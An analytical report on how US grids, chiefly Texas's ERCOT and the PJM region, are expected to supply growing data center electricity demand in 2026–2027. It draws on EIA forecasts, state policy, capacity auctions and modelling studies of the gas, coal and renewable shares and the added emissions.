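Data centers cluster on a few grids, and those grids get their additional electricity from different sources. ERCOT, which serves most of Texas, and PJM, which includes northern Virginia, generated about a third of US electricity in 2025. In EIA's August forecast, they account for 62% of the growth in US generation through 2027. Wind and solar supply 94% of that national growth, but only 57% of the growth on these two grids combined.

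The table shows the August forecast for each grid in BkWh. Load can differ from generation because grids trade power with their neighbors.

| Source | ERCOT 2025 | ERCOT 2027 | Change | PJM 2025 | PJM 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 204.7 | 212.2 | +7.5 | 390.8 | 422.9 | +32.1 |
| Coal | 62.2 | 50.7 | −11.5 | 166.6 | 191.9 | +25.3 |
| Nuclear | 41.6 | 40.4 | −1.2 | 270.0 | 272.1 | +2.1 |
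| Wind | 116.7 | 125.1 | +8.4 | 31.4 | 42.2 | +10.8 |
| Solar | 57.1 | 98.0 | +40.9 | 30.0 | 40.0 | +10.0 |
| Hydropower and other | 1.3 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Total generation | 483.7 | 526.1 | +42.4 | 902.9 | 983.2 | +80.3 |
| Load | 487.1 | 526.1 | +39.0 | 860.9 | 953.0 | +92.1 |

In Texas, wind and solar add 49 BkWh, more than the total increase in generation, and coal output falls. In PJM, wind and solar add 21 BkWh, about a quarter of the increase, while gas supplies 40% and coal 32%. Coal generation rises by 25 BkWh in PJM but falls by 97 BkWh in the rest of the country.

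These amounts are probably somewhat high, because in August EIA expected national generation to grow by 199 BkWh over the two years, 31 BkWh more than it forecast in November. The regional pattern is more reliable, since in September EIA still expected PJM to account for nearly 45% of the growth in US generation, with gas, coal and wind driving PJM's increase in 2027.

### Solar and batteries in Texas

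Solar is overtaking coal in Texas. In May, EIA's *Electricity generation from solar could exceed coal in ERCOT* forecast that solar farms on the ERCOT grid would generate more electricity than coal plants for the first time in a full year, with 78 BkWh in 2026 to coal's 60. The August forecast was slightly lower for both, at 76 and 58 BkWh. In the first half of 2026, solar generated 34 BkWh and coal 28. Gas remains the largest source in Texas, at about 204 BkWh for the year.

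Solar also supplied much of the power when demand was highest. ERCOT's demand reached a record 91,089 MW at 6 p.m. on July 22, 2026, according to *PJM lags badly in renewable, battery buildout, consumers pay the price* (Wamsted, 2026). Wamsted is an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank that favors a faster shift to renewables.

| | August 10, 2023 | July 22, 2026 |
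|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (MW) | 85,508 | 91,089 |
| Solar output in the peak hour (MW) | 10,435 | 28,712 |
| Left for other sources (MW) | 75,073 | 62,377 |
| Wholesale price in the peak hour, per MWh | $4,477 | $29 |

Peak demand grew by 5.6 GW between the 2023 and 2026 records, but the load left for other sources fell by 12.7 GW. Gas and coal plants both produced less in the 2026 peak hour than in the 2023 one.

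As solar output declined in the evening, batteries delivered more than 10,000 MW for over an hour starting at 7:45 p.m., meeting between 10% and 14% of demand. One hour of that output could run a 1 GW data center for ten hours.

Solar and batteries are most useful on hot summer evenings, but a data center needs nearly as much power at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m. At 3 a.m., solar farms produce nothing and many batteries have run down, so Texas relies on wind, gas, coal and nuclear plants. New solar farms let gas plants cut back at midday, while a new data center makes them run harder at night. These changes offset each other in the yearly totals, so solar can account for all of the growth in Texas's power generation even though gas plants supply much of a data center's power overnight.

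### The Texas pause on data centers

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new data centers in Texas until state agencies had audited the projects asking to connect to the grid. Abbott said rapidly growing demand could make the power supply less reliable, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. Public opposition to data centers was also growing.

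The order assigned the audit to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's utilities. Developers had to report their tax breaks, electricity use, on-site generation, water use and cooling systems, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). They also had to disclose who owned and financed each project. The state could refuse a grid connection to developers who didn't comply, as Patel reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

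The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If all of it ran around the clock, that load would use about 436 BkWh a year, nearly as much as the whole ERCOT grid uses now. Even without a pause, developers would not have built close to that much by 2027.

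The governor's order changed less than its wording suggests. ERCOT had already planned to audit several data center proposals, and the order changed the schedule and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but the order did not cover many other projects (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). By mid-September, ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

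Abbott extended the pause on September 21, ordering the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers until the agencies had the information they needed (Hawkins 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). The order could also affect on-site power plants, because gas turbines need air permits.

The regulator had resumed reviewing permits by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT had aimed to finish its audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*) and was due to release the results in the week of December 7 (Focal News, 2026, *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact*). Abbott is leaving office, so a new governor will probably decide what to do with the results.

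### How the pause changed EIA's forecast

EIA finished its August forecast three days after Abbott's first order. EIA cut its forecast of Texas's load growth in 2027 from 14% to 6%, which lowers that year's expected load by about 42 billion kWh. That equals the use of 4.8 GW of data centers running around the clock, about a tenth of the load BloombergNEF thought the audit could delay.

In September, EIA cut its forecast of electricity sales in the West South Central division by 39 BkWh, which may reflect the same revision it made to its ERCOT forecast in August. In August, EIA still expected the division's sales to grow by 64 BkWh in 2027, although it expected ERCOT's load to grow by only 28 BkWh. After the September cut, it expected sales to grow by 29 BkWh. The division includes three states besides Texas, so the two growth figures needn't match exactly, but adding the two cuts together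 would probably exaggerate the effect of the pause.

EIA had little information about the scope of the pause when it made the first cut. It completed the November forecast on November 5, before news that the environmental regulator was reviewing permits again, so Texas demand in 2027 could be higher than EIA expects. But data centers that lost several months of preparation may not open until 2028, even if the state now approves them quickly.

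Most of the change in the Texas forecast is in gas generation. In January, EIA expected gas generation in ERCOT to grow by 23%, or about 47 BkWh, between 2025 and 2027, partly because of data centers. By August, it expected growth of 7.5 BkWh, or 4%. Gas had become cheaper since January, which should have raised gas generation, so EIA most likely cut its forecast because it expected less demand. EIA still expects solar generation in Texas to grow by about 38 BkWh, because the pause didn't stop developers from building solar farms. If EIA adds the data centers back to its forecast, expected gas generation would probably rise again.

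### Gas and coal in PJM

In EIA's August forecast, PJM's load grows by 4.7% in 2026 and 5.7% in 2027, faster than ERCOT's. PJM has far less wind and solar to meet that growth. They generated 7% of PJM's electricity in 2025, compared with 36% of ERCOT's.

In the first half of 2026, PJM's load was 11.0 BkWh higher than a year earlier, but its power plants generated only 4.8 BkWh more. Gas output rose by 4.1 BkWh and solar by 3.0, while coal fell by 2.7. PJM covered the other 6.2 BkWh of the load increase by sending less power to neighboring grids, which then had to generate more or use less. Power plants that had previously served customers elsewhere therefore met some of PJM's growth, and growth accounting for PJM alone can't show how the neighboring grids made up for the lost power.

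In December 2025, EIA expected coal and solar to meet most of the growth in PJM's demand between 2024 and 2026, according to Utility Dive. Gas was expensive in 2025, and coal plants were running more. Gas is cheaper in 2026, so EIA now expects it to lead in meeting demand growth.

Coal still plays a large part in the forecast because PJM has coal plants that run well below capacity. Wamsted gives the example of Keystone and Conemaugh in Pennsylvania, which have two 850 MW units each. Their capacity factors fell from about 80% in the late 2010s to between 20% and 30% in the past three years. Together, the two plants generate about 7 BkWh a year at a 25% capacity factor and would generate about 24 BkWh at 80%. The difference of roughly 16 BkWh, which would require no new construction, is nearly two-thirds of the growth in coal generation that EIA expects across PJM by 2027.

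Wamsted also writes that coal will supply 44% of the growth in PJM's generation, but coal's share in EIA's table is 32%. The 44% matches coal's share of the increase from coal and gas combined, so Wamsted's figure seems to leave out the other sources.

EIA forecasts that wind generation in PJM will grow by 10.8 BkWh, nearly all of it in 2027. That growth is uncertain because much of it probably depends on one large offshore project near Virginia. If the project produces less than EIA expects, gas and coal plants would have to make up most of the difference.

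Local governments in Virginia are also trying to slow the growth of data centers. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The vote will probably have little effect on demand before 2028, because data centers opening by then generally applied before it.

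### PJM's rising power prices

In October, EIA forecast that wholesale electricity prices in PJM would rise 41% in 2026. It expected the national average to rise 11%, to $52 per MWh, mostly because of extreme weather such as winter storm Fern and the hot summer.

Demand in PJM reached a record 168,158 MW on July 2, breaking the record set in 2006. According to Wamsted, prices reached almost $2,000 per MWh in the peak hour and stayed above $200 from late morning until 9:30 p.m. The price in ERCOT's record hour, less than three weeks later, was $29 per MWh.

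Wamsted blames the difference largely on PJM's lack of solar and batteries. That is plausible, since solar farms produce a lot of power on hot afternoons and PJM has very few batteries. But comparing one day on each grid can't separate the effect of solar and batteries from the effects of plant breakdowns, congested power lines or different market rules. Data centers probably contributed to PJM's high prices by using up spare supply, although EIA's forecast doesn't show how much.

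### What PJM's capacity auction buys

PJM also pays power plant owners to have capacity ready during a future 12-month period. Owners submit offers in a capacity auction, and PJM accepts the cheapest ones until it has enough. An owner whose plant doesn't perform in an emergency has to pay a penalty. Batteries can also take part, as can customers who agree to use less power when supplies are short.

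The payments are separate from what plants earn by selling electricity. A peaking plant that runs for 50 hours a year can earn as much from the auction as a plant that runs all year. PJM also adjusts each source's capacity for how much power it is likely to provide during a shortage. A gigawatt of solar counts for much less than a gigawatt of nuclear, because shortages often come on dark winter mornings.

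The auction for June 2028 to May 2029 fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to a December 2026 article in EconoTimes on EIA's forecast. The requirement covers expected peak demand plus a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. PJM aims for a reserve large enough that it expects a shortage only about once in ten years.

The shortfall equals about 4% of July's record demand. It would leave PJM with a smaller reserve than it wants and a higher risk of blackouts in extreme weather, though PJM could still have plenty of power on an ordinary day. PJM has more than a year to find more supply or persuade large customers to cut their use during emergencies.

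The auction result doesn't show which plants will supply data centers, because the auction pays plants to be available, not to generate electricity. But high capacity payments give owners a reason to keep old plants open. Wamsted estimates that the recent surge in capacity prices will cost PJM's customers almost $50 billion over three years, and argues that the payments have given the region's coal plants a temporary reprieve. A plant that stays open for these payments can also generate more electricity when demand rises.

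### Gas plants at data centers

Some companies are building power plants at their data centers, usually because they would otherwise have to wait years for a large enough grid connection. Most of the large projects use gas, which can supply power day and night. Three examples from 2025 show the range of sizes and owners:

- **Memphis, Tennessee:** In July 2025, the county health department gave the AI company xAI a permit to run 15 gas turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW.
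- **New Albany, Ohio:** In June 2025, state regulators approved a 200 MW plant with gas turbines and engines. The pipeline company Williams planned to own it and supply a Meta data center, starting in 2026.
- **Abilene, Texas:** The developer Crusoe planned about 360 MW of gas turbines at a campus that it was building for use by Oracle and OpenAI.

Together these plants have a capacity of about 0.8 GW. If they ran at 70% of capacity, which leaves room for spare units and maintenance, they would generate about 5 BkWh a year, around a quarter of what EIA expects all US commercial sites to generate for themselves in 2027.

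Announced power plants at data centers have much more total capacity than operating ones, but EIA's forecast tables don't list either separately. The tables group together all gas plants that commercial and industrial sites run for themselves. The capacity of that group barely changes, from 18.2 GW at the end of 2025 to 18.3 GW at the end of 2027. EIA therefore seems either to expect almost no new gas plants owned by data centers in those two years or to count them elsewhere.

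Announced power plants are a poor guide to what will operate by 2027. Developers can announce a plant before they have turbines, a permit or a customer, and turbines are in short supply. Some plants are meant to be temporary or to serve as backup once the grid connection is ready, and a backup plant may generate almost nothing even if its capacity is large.

### Where on-site power appears in EIA's statistics

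Whether an on-site plant counts toward EIA's published shares depends on who runs it and whether the site has a grid connection. The annual survey behind the plant data covers sites of at least one megawatt with a connection to the grid, even if the plant mainly serves the site itself. That gives three cases:

| Type of on-site plant | Where EIA would count it | In the published shares? |
|---|---|---|
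| Run by a utility or independent power company, at a site with a grid connection | Electric power sector | Yes |
| Run by the data center's owner, at a site with a grid connection | Commercial sector | No |
| At a site with no grid connection | Probably nowhere | No |

Under these rules, the Williams plant in Ohio would count in the electric power sector if the site has a grid connection, and xAI's turbines in Memphis would count in the commercial sector. Both supply power to data centers, but in that case only the Ohio plant would affect gas's published share of generation.

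It is unclear from EIA's tables whether the commercial category includes all turbines at data centers. The capacity table's heading describes commercial and industrial plants as "combined heat and power plants", which supply useful heat as well as electricity, but many turbines at data centers supply only electricity.

Leaving out on-site plants would understate both gas's share of all generation and its share of the growth, but by different amounts. If data center owners added 5 GW of gas plants after 2025, outside the electric power sector, and ran them at 70% of capacity, the plants would generate about 31 BkWh in 2027. Adding this to the August forecast would raise gas's share of generation that year only slightly, from 39.7% to 40.1%.

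The effect on growth would be much larger. Gas generation would grow by 104 BkWh between 2025 and 2027 instead of 73 BkWh. Total growth would rise from 199 to 229 BkWh, and wind and solar's share of it would fall from 94% to 81%. Renewables would still lead, but the published shares would be leaving out a considerable amount of new demand met by gas.

With 1 GW of such plants, the figures would barely change. Nobody can say which example is more accurate without knowing how much on-site capacity is operating and how often it runs. EIA's proposed survey of data centers could eventually provide that data.

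### Contracts for nuclear, solar and wind power

Technology companies also buy electricity from plants elsewhere on the grid, and some of their largest recent contracts are for nuclear power in PJM. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation, which owns the reactor, had closed it in 2019 and planned to restart it. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW through 2042 from Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that was already running.

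Of the two deals, only the one for the Three Mile Island reactor would add to the power supply. The reactor has a capacity of about 835 MW, so at the average capacity factor for nuclear plants it would generate nearly 7 BkWh a year. At the same capacity factor, Amazon's contract could cover more than 15 BkWh a year, but that electricity was already going to PJM's customers. If Amazon uses it for new data centers, other plants will have to supply those customers.

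EIA's forecast for PJM shows that such contracts have changed nuclear output little so far. Nuclear generation rises by about 2 BkWh, less than 1%, between 2025 and 2027. National nuclear capacity stays the same throughout 2027, so EIA doesn't seem to expect the Three Mile Island reactor to restart that year. Data center companies can therefore contract for large amounts of nuclear power without nuclear plants meeting much of the growth in demand.

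Contracts for solar and wind more often involve new plants, because a developer can use a long-term buyer's commitment to get a loan. In October 2025, for example, Meta agreed to buy the output of a 600 MW solar farm that the French energy company Engie was building in Texas. At the average capacity factor for solar, the farm would generate about 1.2 BkWh a year. A contract signed before construction is evidence that the buyer helped get a plant built, but the developer might have found another buyer.

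Older contracts add nothing to current growth. Amazon's 253 MW wind farm in Scurry County, Texas, which opened in 2017, still produces electricity that Amazon can count against its use, but that output was already in the 2025 total.

Companies often compare the electricity they buy with the electricity they use over a whole year. A 1 GW data center running at full power uses 8.76 BkWh a year, which about 4.3 GW of solar would generate. On a sunny afternoon, those solar farms could produce several times what the data center needs, and other customers would use the surplus. At night the farms would produce nothing, so other plants would supply all of the data center's power for about half the year, even though the company's annual purchases equaled its use.

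## What models say would happen without data center growth

To estimate which plants data centers rely on, researchers simulate the grid twice, once with data centers and once without. They usually keep the weather and all other demand the same, then compare how much power each source generates in the two runs.

The result depends heavily on what can change between the runs. In a short-run model, both runs have the same power plants, so extra demand can only make existing plants run more. A long-run model also calculates which plants companies would build or close, usually by finding the cheapest way to meet demand. In these models, extra demand can lead to new solar farms or gas plants, or keep an old coal plant open.

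### A short-run example

EIA expects total generation to rise by 53 BkWh in 2027. Suppose new data centers require 50 BkWh of generation that year, wind and solar add 95 BkWh, which is within the range estimated earlier, and nuclear and hydropower stay flat.

| Change from 2026 to 2027 (BkWh) | With the data centers | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | +95 | +95 | 0 |
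| Nuclear and hydropower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas and coal | −42 | −92 | +50 |
| Total | +53 | +3 | +50 |

Wind and solar generation increases by more than total generation does, but gas and coal plants supply all the electricity for the new data centers. Fossil generation falls with or without the new data centers, but by 50 BkWh less with them.

However, a data center in the right place could use wind or solar power that would otherwise go unused. The effect depends on how much of this power the grid wastes. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) added 500 MW of data centers to a simulated grid, about 17.5% of its peak demand. The grid was already using nearly all its renewable power, so gas and other fuel-burning plants served almost all the new load. The cheapest plan also included a new 400 MW gas plant.

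Emissions depend heavily on the split between gas and coal. At the rates used earlier, generating 50 BkWh would emit about 19 million tons of carbon dioxide with efficient gas plants and about 50 million with coal plants.

### Estimates with a fixed set of power plants

EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) is the closest published test for 2026 and 2027. It reports the results of the high-demand scenario described earlier. In that scenario, annual load growth is 15% instead of 10% in ERCOT and 4.7% instead of 3.2% in PJM, according to Utility Dive.

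With the higher demand, gas generation grows by 123 BkWh between 2025 and 2027 instead of 29, and coal generation falls by 37 BkWh instead of 68. Gas therefore supplies about 75% of the extra generation (94 BkWh) and coal about 25% (31 BkWh), but coal would cause nearly half of the roughly 66 million tons of additional carbon dioxide.

Texas accounts for 37 BkWh of the extra gas generation. In PJM, the Midwest and the Southeast, coal supplies more than half of the additional electricity because coal plants there have spare capacity. EIA also assumed that the extra demand would raise the price of gas for power plants by about 50 cents per million Btu, which favors coal. If each 10-cent increase adds 3 BkWh of coal generation, the lower of the two estimates given earlier, the higher gas price alone could explain about 15 of the 31 BkWh of extra coal generation.

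Wind and solar supply none of the extra power because EIA gave both scenarios the same power plants. This is reasonable for demand that arrives unexpectedly, but less so for data centers that developers knew about years ago, since some of the solar farms in both scenarios may exist because of those data centers.

EIA compared faster growth with expected growth, but *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared the grid with and without data centers. It calculated the running cost of 3,368 fuel-burning generating units, then modeled the cheapest way to meet each region's demand in both cases for every hour from January 2021 to September 2025.

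The researchers estimate that by 2025 data centers were adding 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month, or 60 to 190 million tons a year. The range is wide because they knew the capacity of many data centers but not how much of it the owners used. The highest figure would require every data center to run at full power all the time, which they consider highly unlikely.

Gas plants supplied almost all the additional power in New England and California, while coal played a large part in much of the upper Midwest. As in EIA's test, the result excludes renewables because Kay and colleagues assumed that wind, solar, hydropower and nuclear output would have been the same without data centers. They also held the flow of power between regions fixed, so plants in a data center's own region have to supply all of its electricity. That assumption fits northern Virginia poorly, because the area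 draws on a grid that stretches to the Midwest.

The model reproduces yearly output better than hourly output. The correlation between modeled and actual generation is 0.86 for a unit's yearly total and 0.63 for single hours, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also assumes a fixed set of plants, which becomes less realistic as demand grows. In the highest forecast through 2028, demand exceeds the available generation in the model in a significant number of hours. In practice, companies would build more plants or fewer data centers.

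### Estimates that include new plants

By 2030 or 2035, companies will have had time to build power plants in response to data center demand. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares two rates of data center growth. *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) compares several growth rates with no growth at all. It comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy, but it uses a public planning model from a government laboratory. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) describes how Jeremiah Johnson and colleagues modeled 26 regions of the grid with and without growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining.

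| Study and year modeled | Comparison | What supplies the extra power | Change in power plant emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, 2030 | Data centers equal 14% of US generation instead of 10% | Existing gas and coal plants supply 55% to 85% | Roughly +10% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2035 | Data centers equal 18% of US generation instead of 12% | Mostly solar and wind, or mostly gas, depending on costs | +6% to +13% |
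| Clemmer and colleagues, 2035 | Medium growth (78 GW of data centers in 2030, up from 31 GW in 2023) instead of none | Gas and coal over 60%, wind and solar nearly 40% | +19% |
| NC State, 2030 | Projected data center and cryptocurrency growth instead of none | Mainly gas and coal, with more renewables if gas is expensive | Up to +28% |

The emissions figures are not directly comparable because Carter's team measured only the effect of growth beyond what they had already expected, while the other two studies removed all data center growth. Those two studies' larger percentages don't necessarily mean that each kilowatthour causes more emissions.

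Carter's team found the same two patterns as in the short-run example. In their baseline, new clean power plants meet all the growth in US demand through 2030 and replace much of the coal capacity that closes. When the team added more data centers, most of the extra power came from existing gas and coal plants. Turbine shortages and long waits for grid connections limit what companies can build by 2030, so the extra demand adds very little capacity.

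After 2030, the response depends on costs. If clean technologies become cheaper quickly and fossil fuels are fairly expensive, the extra data centers more than double new solar capacity. If clean technologies stay expensive and gas is very cheap, companies build mostly gas plants.

Federal policy has a similar effect in Clemmer's results. Under current law, wind and solar grow slowly once the tax credits end, and data centers add 229 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 342 million if data center growth is high. If Congress restored the credits, gas and coal would still supply nearly half of the data centers' power through 2032, but wind and solar would meet nearly all the growth after that.

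Clemmer and colleagues left out the shortage of gas turbines, which could make their estimate for gas too high. They also left out several federal actions against wind and solar projects, which could make their estimate for renewables too high. It is hard to tell which omission matters more.

In the NC State model, cheap gas lowers total emissions but increases the emissions that data centers cause, because the new load brings idle coal plants back into use. When gas is expensive, companies meet more of the new demand with wind and solar farms, which can then compete with gas on cost. Data centers add the most emissions in this model when gas is cheap, and EIA now expects fairly cheap gas in 2027.

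The International Energy Agency expects renewables to supply roughly 45% of the additional electricity for data centers through 2035, with gas generation for them rising by 220 to 285 BkWh, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). This forecast is better known but adds less evidence about the US, because its figures are worldwide and countries differ greatly in their power plants and fuel costs.

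EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) includes a case in which data center servers use 84% more electricity in 2050 than in its "Counterfactual Baseline", which already includes a lot of data center growth. Gas, wind and solar supply more power in every case, coal's share falls, and nuclear output stays about the same in most cases. EIA's narrative describes the generation mix across all its cases but doesn't identify which sources would power the additional servers.

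The baseline also limits how much coal plants could respond, because it keeps a 2024 federal rule that would require those without carbon capture to close or convert to gas by 2038. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed repealing the rule in June 2025. Coal's share of generation falls below 1% by 2050 with the rule and to about 5% without it.

### Do data centers keep coal and gas plants running?

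Many people who think data centers prolong coal use point to 2025, when emissions from US power plants rose 4% as coal generation recovered. *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* (Bittle, 2026) attributes part of the increase to data centers. Coal generation almost doubled in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them.

But the jump in gas prices, which Bittle also mentions, better explains the timing of the rebound, because coal generation fell in 2026 while demand from data centers kept growing.

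The models support the claim that coal would decline faster without data centers. In EIA's test, additional demand cancels nearly half of the expected drop in coal generation. In Clemmer's results under current policies, coal generation falls until 2029 and then levels off because the remaining plants run more as others close. Steve Piper, an energy researcher at S&P Global, told Bittle that he also expects data centers to slow coal's decline but not end it.

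Data centers may also affect which plants close. OEO Blog's *Rising Demand, Rising Stakes for the Electricity Grid* reports that an earlier study, by most of the same researchers as the NC State paper, found that more than 25 GW of old coal capacity in parts of PJM would stay open to serve data centers. That is almost twice the coal capacity due to close nationwide by the end of 2027. The nonprofit Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) links data center demand to utilities' decisions to postpone closing 15 coal plants, which emitted almost 65 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2023.

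Plants kept open by federal emergency orders are a weaker example. One of them, the Campbell plant in Michigan, generated less electricity in each of three recent quarters than it had a year earlier, according to Bittle, so keeping it open did not cause the national rebound.

New coal plants are much less likely. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) modeled the cheapest way to serve new data centers and factories on a simulated grid resembling ERCOT. The cheapest plan added solar and gas plants, with gas helping to meet the steady demand. When gas plants took four years to build instead of three, the plan shifted toward wind. It included no new coal or nuclear plants, even when gas plants took six years to build.

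### Do data centers speed up solar, storage and nuclear power?

Technology companies can afford to get clean power plants built, and often want to. Corporate buyers of all kinds contracted for about 130 GW of clean power in the US from 2014 through 2025, according to Carter's team. Google alone signed contracts for more than 8 GW in 2024. If such contracts lead to plants that would not otherwise be built, a model that treats data centers only as extra demand will underestimate how much clean power they add.

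Some long-run models do show a large increase in renewables. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models the PJM grid, starting with about 21 GW of renewables and storage. By 2040, that capacity grows to 389 GW with high data center demand, but only to 229 GW if the AI industry shrinks. Storage makes up about 30% of the total in each case, so the high-demand case has roughly 48 GW more storage.

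Those numbers depend on the study's climate goals. The goals ruled out new gas plants, and coal plants closed at the maximum allowed rate of 3 GW a year in every case, so renewables and storage were almost the only sources left to meet additional demand. The result is useful for planning how to power data centers cleanly, but it is weak evidence of what companies will build without those goals.

The better evidence for solar is that companies added it in the Texas-like model and in the more favorable of Carter's scenarios, neither of which ruled out gas. Both results are about plants that companies have several years to build.

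The models are less useful for nuclear power. Clemmer's team found no new nuclear capacity under current policies because it costs more than the alternatives. But their model minimizes cost, and Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor even though a cheaper source might have been available. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out deals like this. EIA's long-term outlook also excludes new federal nuclear programs that don't yet have specific construction plans.

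### Data centers that adjust their power use

Most of these models assume that data centers can't change when they use electricity, but some computing can be delayed. For example, a company might pause training an AI model for a few hours while continuing to answer users' requests. Google is testing this with utilities in three states, according to Clemmer's team.

Cutting a data center's power use only when the grid is under stress would barely change which fuels supply it. A 1 GW data center that cut its use in half for 100 hours a year would save 0.05 billion kWh, or about 0.6% of what it would use in a year at full power. But because the grid needs enough plants to meet its highest demand, cutting back during those hours could reduce the need for new peaking plants.

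Flexible demand could also let more data centers connect sooner. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the US grid may have room for more than 100 GW of flexible load without a major expansion, Latitude Media reports. If that load ran almost all year, it would use close to 876 BkWh, about a fifth of current US generation. With few new plants, existing gas and coal plants would have to supply most of it. Flexibility could therefore increase total fossil generation, even though it makes the grid easier to run.

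Shifting work to different hours each day has a larger effect. Mazumder and Sang (2026), in *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling on Cost, Emissions*, simulated this on a test grid with 2,000 connection points. Flexible jobs moved to hours when power was cheap, typically those with high renewable output. Jobs that needed an immediate response kept their original times.

On other grids, power is cheap at night because coal plants keep running when demand is low. Moving a kilowatthour of use to an hour when a coal plant would supply it, from one when an efficient gas plant would, adds about 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Moving it instead to an hour when solar power would otherwise go to waste saves about 0.4 kilograms.

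Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, found that shifting demand away from peak hours helped both renewables and plants that run around the clock, and lowered costs in every scenario they tested. MIT's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) puts the savings at up to 5%. It says this flexibility speeds up the shift to clean power in regions with a lot of wind and solar but could raise emissions by up to 3% on grids that depend heavily on fossil fuels.

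According to MIT Sloan, data centers would have to move more than 20% of their electricity use to off-peak hours, and in some cases about half, to achieve results like these. Flexible data centers are still at the pilot stage, so they are unlikely to change the national generation mix much by 2027.

### What remains uncertain about 2026 and 2027

None of these studies removes data centers from EIA's November forecast. EIA's test comes closest, but the agency has since cut its forecasts of Texas demand and gas prices. With less growth in Texas, where gas supplies much of the additional power, a larger share of new demand would be in regions where coal plants increase output to meet it. Lower gas prices could also leave more coal plants idle and available. Both changes suggest coal's share of the extra generation could now be higher than 25%.

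Still, EIA's 75% to 25% split between gas and coal allows a rough estimate of the added emissions. Data centers will probably require 65 to 105 BkWh more generation in 2027 than in 2025. If existing gas and coal plants supply all of it in that proportion, gas would provide about 49 to 79 BkWh and coal 16 to 26, adding roughly 34 to 55 million tons of carbon dioxide. The forecast implies that total power plant emissions will fall by 50 to 80 million tons over those two years, but they would fall considerably more without the new data centers.

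This estimate assumes that developers would have built the same wind and solar farms without data center growth, which no short-run model can test. EIA's forecast implies that wind and solar generation will grow by 164 to 190 BkWh between 2025 and 2027. That growth would supply all the new data centers' power only if data center demand caused between a third and two-thirds of it.

Corporate contracts make it plausible that data center growth has some effect on solar and wind construction. Companies contracted for 130 GW from 2014 through 2025, an average of about 11 GW a year, and technology companies have recently been signing contracts faster than that. By comparison, EIA expects 46 GW of solar and wind capacity to open each year in 2026 and 2027. But many of the companies that signed contracts don't run data centers, some projects would have found other customers, and developers have their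 own reason to build now because the tax credits are ending.

The short-run models also leave out data centers' effect on coal closures. They assume the same plants are open with and without data centers, even though an owner may keep a plant open because it expects data centers to need it. Long-run models can include that response, but they generally keep a plant open only if that is part of the cheapest plan. A utility may instead keep one open because it expects demand that never arrives, or because the federal government orders it to.
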